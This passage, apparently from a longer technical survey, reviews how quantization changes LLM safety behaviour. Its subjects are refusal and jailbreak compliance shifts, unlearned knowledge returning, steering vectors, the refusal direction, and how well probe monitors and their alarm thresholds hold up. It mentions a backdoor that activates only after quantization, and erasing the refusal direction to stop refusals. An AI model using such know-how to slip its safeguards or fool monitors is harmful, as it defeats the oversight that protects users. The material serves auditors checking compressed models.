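Different quantization methods produced different shifts in the same model, as expected if the pattern of the error matters. Kaya built several quantized versions of the two models that had shifted and ran all but one in mlx-lm. Kaya ran the other, which used the common GGUF format Q4_K_M, in llama.cpp and compared it with the original model in the same program.

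| Build | Bits per weight | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit RTN | 4.50 | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 4.50 | −5.2 | build failed |
| 4-bit AWQ | 4.50 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 | −0.7 |

Three of the Llama builds use the same number of bits per weight, but their shifts range from −10.3 to +1.0. AWQ removed the shift in Llama but left most of it in Qwen2.5-3B. In both models, MXFP4 worsened text prediction more than any other working build, but it produced the largest shift in one model and none in the other. A behavioural result for one build is therefore weak evidence about another build of the same model, even at the same bit width.

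The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a different fault. In 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, it continued past the end of its answer and made up the user's next message. It would have passed a test that counted only harmful replies.

### Quality scores as a substitute for safety tests

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines the shortcut of checking a compressed model's quality first and testing its safety later or not at all, which Kadadekar describes as common practice. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, each at several levels of GGUF compression and most also in AWQ and GPTQ versions. This gives 51 combinations of model and format, including 6 baselines. Kadadekar scored quality partly with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's answer with that of a reference answer.

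In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points. In a tenth combination, quality fell by slightly more than 2 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
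| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (GGUF, about 3 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (GGUF, about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (GGUF, about 2 bits) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The ten include seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, but no GGUF build of 4 bits or more. A team that checked only quality could have approved all ten.

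The 8-point rise in BERTScore for Llama-3.2-1B may reflect a change in length or style, since compression is unlikely to improve a model's answers that much. The refusal figures also depend on the measure used. The table uses the study's direct refusal measure, but Kadadekar also had a language model judge the refusals. By that count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would have fallen below the 10-point cutoff, while AWQ and GPTQ builds still changed by as much as 57 and 51 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that using its labels changed none of the ten classifications.

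Kadadekar also correlated each quality score with each safety score within each model. For all 36 pairs of scores, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This rules out a simple rule such as "if quality holds, refusal holds", but it does not show that the models truly differ in how quality relates to safety. If quality and safety were unrelated, six models would still show mixed signs by chance about 97% of the time.

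The study then asks whether measurements inside the model could identify the dangerous builds. This bears directly on interpretability audits, since a reliable internal warning sign would spare an auditor much of the behavioural testing. Kadadekar tried four diagnostics on the uncompressed models and their AWQ and GPTQ copies, 17 versions in all:

- The change in the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply did not distinguish dangerous builds from others (p = 0.61).
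- The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every build, including those that refused far less, which is possible because a direction can stay the same while activations move along it.
- Changes in calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) were unrelated to the danger.
- Neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts suffered about 1.4 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This was a clear effect across the builds, but it was no stronger in the dangerous ones.

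These tests covered only 11 compressed builds, 7 of them dangerous, so they could have missed a moderately useful signal. But they give an auditor no reason to accept a good result from measuring a model's internals in place of a refusal test.

A measure based on the wording of refusals did better. Builds that refused less often also tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed ones. However, Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs on the same data, and the best single feature alone flagged nine of the ten. The score also requires running harmful prompts on both versions, so it saves little work compared with measuring refusal directly.

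### Where the studies disagree

When both studies quantized Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, the quantized model refused 22.7 points less often than the original in Kadadekar's study, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts hardly changed in Kaya's (+1.0 point, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8). The GPTQ results point in opposite directions, since the quantized model refused 20.9 points less often in Kadadekar's study but complied 5.2 points less often in Kaya's.

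The prompts may explain part of this. Kadadekar's refusal figures come from AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, whereas Kaya used disguised ones. A refusal rate has more room to fall when it starts near 100%, as it does on plain requests, and the original Llama already complied with 45% of the jailbreaks. When Kaya tested the RTN build on plain requests with no opening supplied, compliance dropped slightly, from 6.4% to 4.4%, but Kaya did not run the AWQ build on those prompts.

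The two AWQ builds also almost certainly have different weights, because Kaya made one with mlx-lm and Kadadekar made the other with AutoAWQ. Kaya compared each build with the original in the same program. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and used separate software for AWQ and GPTQ. The 51 combinations include one baseline per model, apparently from the GGUF series. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ figures include any effect of changing programs, such as a different chat template. This could explain why the dangerous builds are concentrated in those two formats, but a simpler possible explanation is that the two methods do more damage.

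A third difference is that Kaya uses a judge to check whether each reply does what the user requested, while Kadadekar counts refusals. A rambling or incoherent reply is neither a refusal nor compliance, so a build that had started to ramble instead of refusing would look much worse in Kadadekar's figures than in Kaya's. Reading a few dozen of the replies that stopped being refusals would show whether this happened.

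Kaya's result is better controlled, because it has a null build and a baseline in the same software. But it covers one AWQ file on one set of prompts, which is too little to show that AWQ preserves safety behaviour in general. The studies do agree on Q4_K_M, which both ran in llama.cpp or software based on it. Kaya found no shift in either model tested, and in Kadadekar's study, refusal as scored by the judge changed by at most 2.7 points in each of six models.

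Results from other audits are just as mixed. One that Kaya cites covered 66 quantized variants, checked its judge model against human labels, and found that no quantization method was consistently the safest. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that all four quantization methods it tested made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct comply with more harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues' results show why the baseline has to match the test conditions. They tested the 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama with more random sampling than the ordinary settings use, and it complied with 42.4% of the requests. The original model complied with 29.8% under the same sampling and 0.3% under ordinary settings. AWQ therefore raised compliance by about 13 points, rather than the 42 points implied by comparison with the ordinary settings.

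The other three methods fine-tune the model on sample data as part of quantization. The table shows how often Llama complied when that data was harmless.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Compliance was far above 0.3% in every case, but going from 8 bits to 4 made almost no difference, so the main cause is probably the fine-tuning rather than the rounding. When the sample data consisted of ten harmful examples, compliance at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85%. If a provider's quantization included fine-tuning, an auditor should treat the build as a newly trained model and ask what data it was fine-tuned on.

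The 8-bit AWQ copy of Llama is harder to explain because it complied with 39.1% of requests, 9 percentage points more than the original under the same sampling, without any fine-tuning. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no such shift. An 8-bit copy is therefore a reasonable candidate for a null build, but the auditor has to confirm that the copy's shift is small before relying on it.

### Unlearned knowledge can return

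Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse, which is called unlearning. They fine-tune a finished model so that it can no longer reproduce or answer questions about selected material, such as private data or copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful for everything else. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. With one method, applied to the Harry Potter novels, retained knowledge rose from 13% to about 89%.

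Quantization can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.12 to 0.11, and the step between allowed values is 0.1. Both numbers round to 0.1, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to most weights, quantizing the unlearned model gives nearly the same result as quantizing the original model. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that a weight is likely to round to the same value before and after unlearning if it changes by less than half a step.

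The chance that a change survives can be estimated. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, a change of size $\delta$ moves it across a boundary with probability

$$P(\text{rounded value changes}) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the step. A change of a tenth of a step would therefore alter about one rounded weight in ten. An 8-bit step is about 18 times smaller than a 4-bit one, so the same change would exceed a whole step and alter every weight. On this arithmetic, 8-bit quantization should preserve much more of the unlearning, and a good result at 8 bits would be no evidence about a 4-bit build.

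Unlearning methods keep changes to the weights small because larger changes damage the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and Zhang and colleagues point out that common unlearning benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Most methods also penalise any loss of performance on material the model should keep. In one benchmark they cite, the model lost 18% of its performance after unlearning with this penalty, and nearly all of it when the same method was used without the penalty.

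Zhang and colleagues propose using a higher learning rate but updating only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. They report that this reduces the recovery of that knowledge, but that the method depends heavily on its settings and can leave the model unstable. *QUAIL* proposes accounting for quantization during unlearning.

The direction of this change is easier to predict than that of the shifts in refusal Kaya measured, because rounding moves the model back towards what it was before unlearning. An auditor can therefore test for the return of the removed knowledge. The prompts must ask about the removed material, since an ordinary refusal test would not reveal the problem. If the model from before unlearning is available, the auditor should run the same prompts on it to see how much of the original knowledge the build has recovered.

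Ordinary safety training does not seem to disappear in the same way, at least in the models Kaya tested. The 4-bit Llama still complied with fewer than one in twenty plain harmful requests, so its refusal training had largely survived quantization. But Kaya also notes that an attacker can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it.

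## Checking steering vectors and the refusal direction

Steering vectors computed on the reference model need their own test on a quantized build, whether or not the build's refusal rate has changed. The test usually starts with recomputing each vector on the build and measuring the angle between the old and new versions.

Most steering vectors, including the refusal direction, are differences in means. If $h(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token position, and there are $n$ harmful prompts $x^{+}$ and $n$ harmless prompts $x^{-}$, the direction is

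$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

Running the same prompts through the build gives a second vector, $r_q$. The cosine similarity of the two is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r \cdot r_q}{\|r\|\,\|r_q\|}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Cosine similarities near 1 make changes in direction look smaller than they are. The table shows what happens when an auditor uses the original model's vector on a version whose own direction has rotated.

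| Cosine | Angle | Push along the build's direction | Push at right angles to it | Left over after erasing the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 99.9% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 99.0% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.945 | 19.1° | 94.5% | 33% | 11% |

The loss of useful push is small even at a cosine of 0.945, and the auditor can restore it by raising the strength by about 6%. The sideways push is a bigger concern because nobody knows in advance whether it will have no effect or change some other behaviour. The last column applies to removing a direction from the activations, as Arditi and colleagues did to stop models from refusing. It gives the share of the build's own direction that survives, $1-\cos^2\theta$.

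The cosine also doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. If quantization halved the distance between the harmful and harmless means without changing the direction from one to the other, the cosine would still be 1, so the auditor should also record the lengths of both vectors.

### How much of the angle comes from the prompts

Two samples of prompts give slightly different directions even in a single unchanged model. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, estimates how different. If a researcher splits the $n$ prompts of each kind into two halves and computes a direction from each half, the expected cosine between them is about

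$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the activation vector, and $\rho$ is the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread of the activations in one dimension. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, $d$ is 1,536 and Varshney measured a $\rho$ of about 61 at one layer. With 89 prompts of each kind and no quantization, $\kappa$ is about 218 and the expected cosine is 0.982, an angle of 11°.

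Varshney then computed the refusal direction on simulated quantized copies, using the same 89 prompts of each kind. The cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 (an angle of about 15°) at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.9803 (standard deviation 0.0052). The 4-bit result is about three standard deviations below that average, so Varshney concludes that rounding rotated the direction. This test is strict because using the same prompts in both models cancels much of the sampling noise. At 8 bits, Varshney reports only that the test detected no rotation, since it cannot detect a drop in cosine of less than about 0.01.

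Shared prompts can also inflate a cosine. If the harmful and harmless activations overlapped heavily, both estimated directions would mostly reflect sampling noise, and they could agree closely even if the true direction had changed. This is not a problem in Varshney's data, because noise makes up only about 1% of the vector's squared length. Readers need $n$, $d$ and $\rho$ to check a published cosine for this problem. Kaya cites cosines above 0.99 that Chhabra and Khalili found for the refusal direction after 8-bit and AWQ quantization, but Varshney notes that Chhabra and Khalili do not report the number of prompts.

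### Vectors recomputed at each precision

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) is the broadest test of steering on quantized models. It covers four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), each at 16 bits, in INT8 and in NF4. Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector on every version from the same pairs of contrasting texts, so all their vectors were refitted, in the terms used here. They repeated the whole procedure with five different samples.

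Quantization changed the directions only slightly. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector ranged from 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and from 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4. Llama had the lowest NF4 values (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma the highest (0.988 to 0.990).

Bhandari and Wade steered two behaviours, the sentiment of the model's text and the length of its reasoning. They did not compare versions at the same steering strength, since one version might simply respond more strongly than another. For each version, they found the strength $\alpha^{*}$ at which sentiment reached a fixed target, usually half of the largest effect seen in the 16-bit model. They then measured how much accuracy the steering cost on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems:

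$$\text{cost} = \text{accuracy}(0) - \text{accuracy}(\alpha^{*})$$

At 16 bits, steering sentiment caused a loss of 2 to 5 percentage points. Across Qwen, Llama and Mistral, the loss was 1.0 point smaller in INT8 than at 16 bits, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to +0.7. Bhandari and Wade call the two losses equivalent because this interval lies within the 3-point margin they had set in advance. In NF4 the loss was 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from −6.7 to +3.3, so the result is inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade treat both results as descriptive because the results cover only three of the 12 combinations of model and behaviour in their plan.

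The strength needed to reach the target ranged from 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, with no consistent increase or decrease. Rotation of the vector cannot explain this, since each version used its own vector. An auditor therefore cannot work out the right strength for a build from the cosine alone.

Mistral's results show why steering comparisons need each build's unsteered accuracy. Steering appeared to reduce accuracy by 8 points less in the NF4 copy than in the original. But NF4 had already reduced Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.545 to 0.365 before any steering, so the copy had less accuracy to lose. Judged only by the drop from steering, the most damaged build would look the most robust. INT8 reduced Mistral's unsteered accuracy to 0.480. A separate set of runs gave nearly the same figures. The other three models lost between 2 and 5 points under NF4.

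Reasoning length was much harder to control. Pushing towards longer reasoning had a gradual effect at first, with Qwen's typical reply growing from 203 to 258 tokens, for example. At higher strengths, replies ran to the 2,048-token limit, and then the output broke down. Pushing towards shorter reasoning had only a slight effect before the models began to return nothing.

| Model | Typical length of activation vector | Strengths with few failed replies | Same range as share of activation length | Most shortening before collapse |
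|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to +40 | 15% either way | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to +200 | 50% either way | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 38% either way | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 64% down, 85% up | 30% |

The usable strengths differ by a factor of 50 between Mistral and Gemma, mostly because the models' activations differ in size. Bhandari and Wade scale their vectors to length 1, so the strength is the length of the vector added to the activations. Dividing it by the activation length gives the much narrower range in the fourth column. Quantized copies failed in the same two ways as the originals, at broadly the same strengths.

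These failures also spoiled the comparison of how much accuracy is lost when steering length. When every reply at some strength failed, the analysis recorded a length of zero. For three of the four models, this counted as the largest effect, so the target fell where the output was collapsing. Bhandari and Wade fixed the method by excluding strengths at which more than 10% of replies failed, but some runs were still unusable, and they make no firm claim about how much steering length reduces accuracy.

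### Using the old vector on the quantized model

An auditor with a vector from the reference model wants to know whether it also works on the build. Bhandari and Wade left this question for later work. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tests it on two small base models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, with the goal of making their text less toxic. Makarov computed the difference in means between 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, added it at one middle layer, and had each model continue 3,000 fairly toxic prompts. A classifier scored the continuations.

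Makarov also tested three "maps" that are more complicated than a single vector. They sort activations into clusters and shift each token's activation according to which clusters are nearest. They have more parts that quantization could disrupt, so they are a harder test of transfer.

Makarov ran every map twice on each NF4 model, once transferred from the full-precision model and once refitted. Any difference between the two results comes from using an out-of-date map. Comparing the transferred map's results on the NF4 and original models would not isolate this effect, because NF4 also changes the model's unsteered behavior. It raised the toxicity of unsteered Granite by 12% and of unsteered Gemma by 8%, though the Gemma increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

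Transferring the plain vector and two of the maps instead of refitting them made no significant difference to toxicity at any of three strengths on either model. For the remaining map, the refitted copy left more toxicity than the transferred one in four of six comparisons. This result may be due to chance, because Makarov refitted the map only once and it is unstable. Restarting its clustering with a different random seed changes its average push as much as NF4 quantization does.

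Makarov calls the main result an absence of evidence, not a test of equivalence. Suppose transferring a vector raises a toxicity score from 0.025 to 0.030, with an uncertainty of 0.010 either way. The rise is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval doesn't rule out a rise to 0.040. The upper end of the interval limits the possible harm. In Makarov's data, the 95% intervals rule out transfer adding more than 14% to the toxicity that remains after plain steering. At the highest strength tested for transfer, plain steering reduced the average score from 0.167 to 0.025 on Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 on Granite, so transfer would add at most about 0.004 on Gemma and 0.007 on Granite.

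Whether that is small enough depends on the use. Makarov set an equivalence margin of 10% for another comparison in the same paper, and a result that allows for 14% would probably not meet it. The result is good enough for an auditor who only needs to know that the old vector still removes most of the toxicity.

It was also a fairly easy case. In Makarov's models, a plain vector computed from text averages kept a cosine of 0.993 to 0.996 with the original under NF4, while in Bhandari and Wade's study the cosine fell as low as 0.945 for Llama-3.1-8B. NF4 moved Makarov's vector by 11% to 13% of its length, and Makarov estimates that fitting it on entirely new comments would have moved it by a similar amount. An auditor who would trust a vector computed from someone else's prompts therefore has little reason to distrust one rotated by that amount, but the 19° rotation implied by the Llama-3.1-8B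 result needs its own test.

The evidence for refusal is thinner. Varshney generated 45,000 replies to test whether refusal vectors from the full-precision model work on quantized copies, but withheld the rates because the replies were labelled by a simple phrase-matching program that nobody had checked against human judgement. Varshney does report that erasing the full-precision direction removed a large part of refusal at every precision tested. This is a useful sign, but it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and does not show whether the effect was equally strong in each copy.

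### Why refusal can change while its direction stays the same

The refusal directions in Kadadekar's quantized builds had cosine similarities above 0.97 with the original model's, yet some builds' refusal rates fell by up to 68 percentage points. Both can be true because the direction only shows where the model represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Refusal also depends on how far along that direction a prompt's activation lies and on what later layers do with it.

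Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's activation lies more than 3 units along the refusal direction, and quantization moves every activation back by 0.5 units.

| | Positions of five harmful prompts | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Difference | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 3.2, 3.3, 3.6, 4.4, 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Quantized build | 2.7, 2.8, 3.1, 3.9, 5.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 3 of 5 |

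The shift is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one mean from the other. The direction and its length are unchanged, so the cosine is 1, even though refusal has fallen by 40 points.

The same drop can occur without any change in these activations. If rounding altered the later layers so that the model refused only above 3.5, it would no longer refuse the prompts at 3.2 and 3.3, and no measurement at this layer could detect the change.

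Quantization also affects steering. In the reference model, a harmless prompt starts at position 0, and the vector has to push it 3 units to make the model refuse. In the quantized build, the prompt starts at −0.5, so the vector has to push it 3.5 units, or 17% more. A rotation to a cosine of 0.945 would by itself raise the required push by only 6%.

In the example, only prompts close to the boundary changed sides. Studies of other kinds of model find the same pattern. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score replies so that developers can train on the preferred ones. It treats quantization as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the margin $m$, the gap between the scores of two replies. The chance that the model's preference reverses is then

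$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation gives a 31% chance, and a margin of two gives 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of reversals occurred at margins below two standard deviations.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports similar figures for a model that picks answers to questions. The original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 on 16% of the questions, and these accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the build. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the original model's margin alone separated changed from unchanged decisions with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.99.

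The noise formula is not reliable enough to replace a test. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B used as a judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. It also assumes that errors average to zero, whereas the rounding errors in Kaya's builds pushed refusal in a particular direction. Margins still help explain why the same amount of rounding can change a model's response to jailbreaks while barely affecting its response to plain harmful requests, which it refuses by a wide margin.

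The cosine doesn't show how far quantization moves activations along the refusal direction, so this has to be measured separately. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures it in models that store cached keys and values at 3 bits. The error along the refusal direction was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral, and the paper links this to Qwen's loss of refusals. However, Kaya found that activations also moved along the direction in builds and settings where refusal did not change, so the measurement is a poor way to predict a change in refusal, though it can suggest why a known one happened.

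### How to check a steering vector

These results suggest a sequence of four checks on the build that users receive.

1. **Compare the directions.** Run the same prompts through both versions with the same chat template, and compute the vector on each. Record the cosine, both lengths and the number of prompts. Splitting the prompts in half within the build shows how much of the angle is sampling noise. A low cosine is a good reason to refit the vector, but a high one is only a reason to carry on with the checks.

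2. **Sweep the strength.** Try the transferred and the refitted vector at a range of strengths, up to the point where the output breaks down, and count empty, endless and repetitive replies at each step. A single setting can mislead. One of Varshney's methods made the model refuse nearly all harmless prompts at one strength and none at four times that strength, possibly because the text had become incoherent.

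3. **Measure the unsteered baseline.** Test both versions at strength zero, on the behaviour that the vector controls and on general ability. Without these figures, damage from quantization can look like a cost of steering, or can hide one, as it did for Mistral.

4. **Test the effect and the side effects.** Choose a strength, then use new prompts to compare the transferred vector with the refitted one, against a margin fixed beforehand. Ability tests should make the model write its answers. Bhandari and Wade first used a multiple-choice test that reads the answer from a single pass, and because they steered only the last token, accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all tokens, it fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

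If the refitted vector works but the transferred one does not, the auditor can replace the vector and keep the method. If both fail at strengths that worked on the reference model, the layers that turn the direction into behaviour have probably changed, and the auditor has to use the build to retest any explanation of refusal based on that direction.

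## Rechecking probes and their alarm thresholds on a quantized model

A probe only reads activations, so damage in later layers does not affect it, though that damage can stop a steering vector from working. But if the probe is used as an alarm, its threshold may need resetting even when its AUC has not changed.

### How a score can change

A linear probe's score for an input $x$ is a weighted sum of activations plus an offset:

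$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight per dimension and $b$ is the offset. The alarm goes off when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If quantization adds an error $e(x)$ to the activations, the score changes by $w \cdot e(x)$, so an error at right angles to $w$ has no effect, however large it is. An auditor who scores the same text on both versions can fit a straight line to the pairs of scores:

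$$s_q(x) = a\,s(x) + c + \varepsilon(x)$$

The intercept $c$ moves every score by the same amount, the slope $a$ stretches or shrinks the scores, and the remainder $\varepsilon(x)$ differs from one input to the next. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the intercept and a positive slope leave it unchanged, but the remainder can change it by reordering inputs. All three can change how often the alarm goes off.

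Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms.

| Change in the build's scores | AUC | False alarms at 2.33 | Harmful cases caught at 2.33 | Caught after resetting to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 0.3 | 0.983 | 2.1% | 83% | 75% |
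| All scores fall by 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.4% | 64% | 75% |
| All scores shrink by a fifth | 0.983 | 0.2% | 53% | 75% |
| Random error with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.971 | 1.9% | 73% | 64% |

Someone who counted only false alarms would mistake the downward shift and the shrinkage for improvements. A new threshold fully corrects the shifts and the shrinkage, but not the random error. That error lowers AUC by only 0.012, but it lowers the share of harmful cases the probe catches by 11 percentage points at the same false-alarm rate.

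Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter more when a probe checks every step of a long task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent checks as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the rate for a single check. Over 20 checks, the increase in the table would raise that chance from 18% to 35%.

Varshney compared shifts with weakened signals on constructed data. A large shift left AUC unchanged at 0.804 but reduced accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that retraining the probe could have. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

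These data show what the measures can detect, but not how often either failure happens. Varshney gives one relevant measurement from a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The size of the activations along the refusal direction averaged 93.3% of the original at 4 bits and 100.7% at 8 bits. The drop at 4 bits could reflect a shift, a shrinkage or both, and its effect on false alarms would depend on where the threshold lies.

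### Probes used unchanged on quantized copies

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on 16-bit Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. For each of these targets, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using different subsets of the data.

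The study also covers fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and with QLoRA, which does the same for a copy of the model quantized to NF4.

| Update | Probe tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
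| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

This is good evidence that plain quantization rarely destroys a probe's ability to rank cases, at least in these two models. Fine-tuning is a much greater risk, so an auditor who learns that a provider fine-tuned the model while quantizing it should expect the old probe to need repair. The QLoRA figures don't show how much the 4-bit base adds to the damage, because they come from one safety add-on per model, while the LoRA figures combine three different add-ons.

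The 840 quantization tests cover only 28 combinations of seven builds and four kinds of probe, with each combination repeated across layers and overlapping training samples. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 16 tests, which could all come from as few as three combinations. Duan's 95% interval for the rate of such drops, 1.2% to 3.1%, is probably too narrow because Duan treated the tests as independent.

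The table also doesn't show whether the original threshold still works, because AUC would be the same if every score had shifted by the same amount. Even a small fall in AUC can matter at a low false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, random error that lowered AUC by 0.006 would mean the probe caught 69% of harmful cases instead of 75%, even after the auditor reset the threshold.

Duan's pooled results, which include fine-tuning, show a similar gap. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUC was 0.014, while the median fall in the share of cases caught at 1% false alarms was 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is imprecise because each test set had at most 300 prompts, about half of them benign, so a 1% false-alarm rate means only one or two benign prompts are flagged.

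Duan's labels describe the prompts rather than the quantized model's responses, so a probe could detect harmful requests as well as before even if the quantized model had started to comply with them. Varshney makes the same point when comparing Duan's stable probes with the loss of refusals that Kadadekar measured.

### Evidence from refitted probes

Several other studies report good probe results on quantized models, but they fitted the probe to the quantized model, so they show only that the model still encodes the information. *ApexQuant* (2026), which proposes a quantization method, also applies the original classifier unchanged, but on image models.

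In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the largest models in this group. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations to flag deceptive replies, then sent those replies to a more reliable labeller. They report that storing the base model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 affected neither the detector's AUC nor its false-positive rate in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

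The result is useful to a developer who plans to train a detector on a 4-bit model. It is less useful for judging a detector trained before quantization, because the method fits a detector to the activations of the base model in use. The method also sets the threshold to catch a chosen share of lies, which would hide any shift in the scores.

*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) repeats a measurement of how readily safety-related content can be read from a model's activations. For Gemma-2-9b-it, the AUC was 0.965 at 16 bits and 0.961 in NF4. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated fits (0.007). This too is only evidence that the information remains readable.

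*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures the distance between harmful and benign prompts in units of their typical spread. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance fell from 5.67 at 16 bits to 5.42 at INT4. This 4.4% drop was the largest across the three safety concepts tested. In the earlier example, where the two means are 3 apart, the same percentage drop would reduce the share of harmful cases caught at a 1% false alarm rate from 75% to 71%.

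The estimate comes from 16 pairs of prompts, and Messenger gives no uncertainty for the quantized value. For the 16-bit model, resampling the pairs gave an interval from 4.0 to 10.3. Using the same prompts on both versions probably removes some of this uncertainty, but perhaps not enough to establish a change as small as 4.4%. The distance also predicts behaviour poorly. An "uncensored" fine-tune of the same Llama model scored 5.45 but complied with nearly all of 20 harmful requests.

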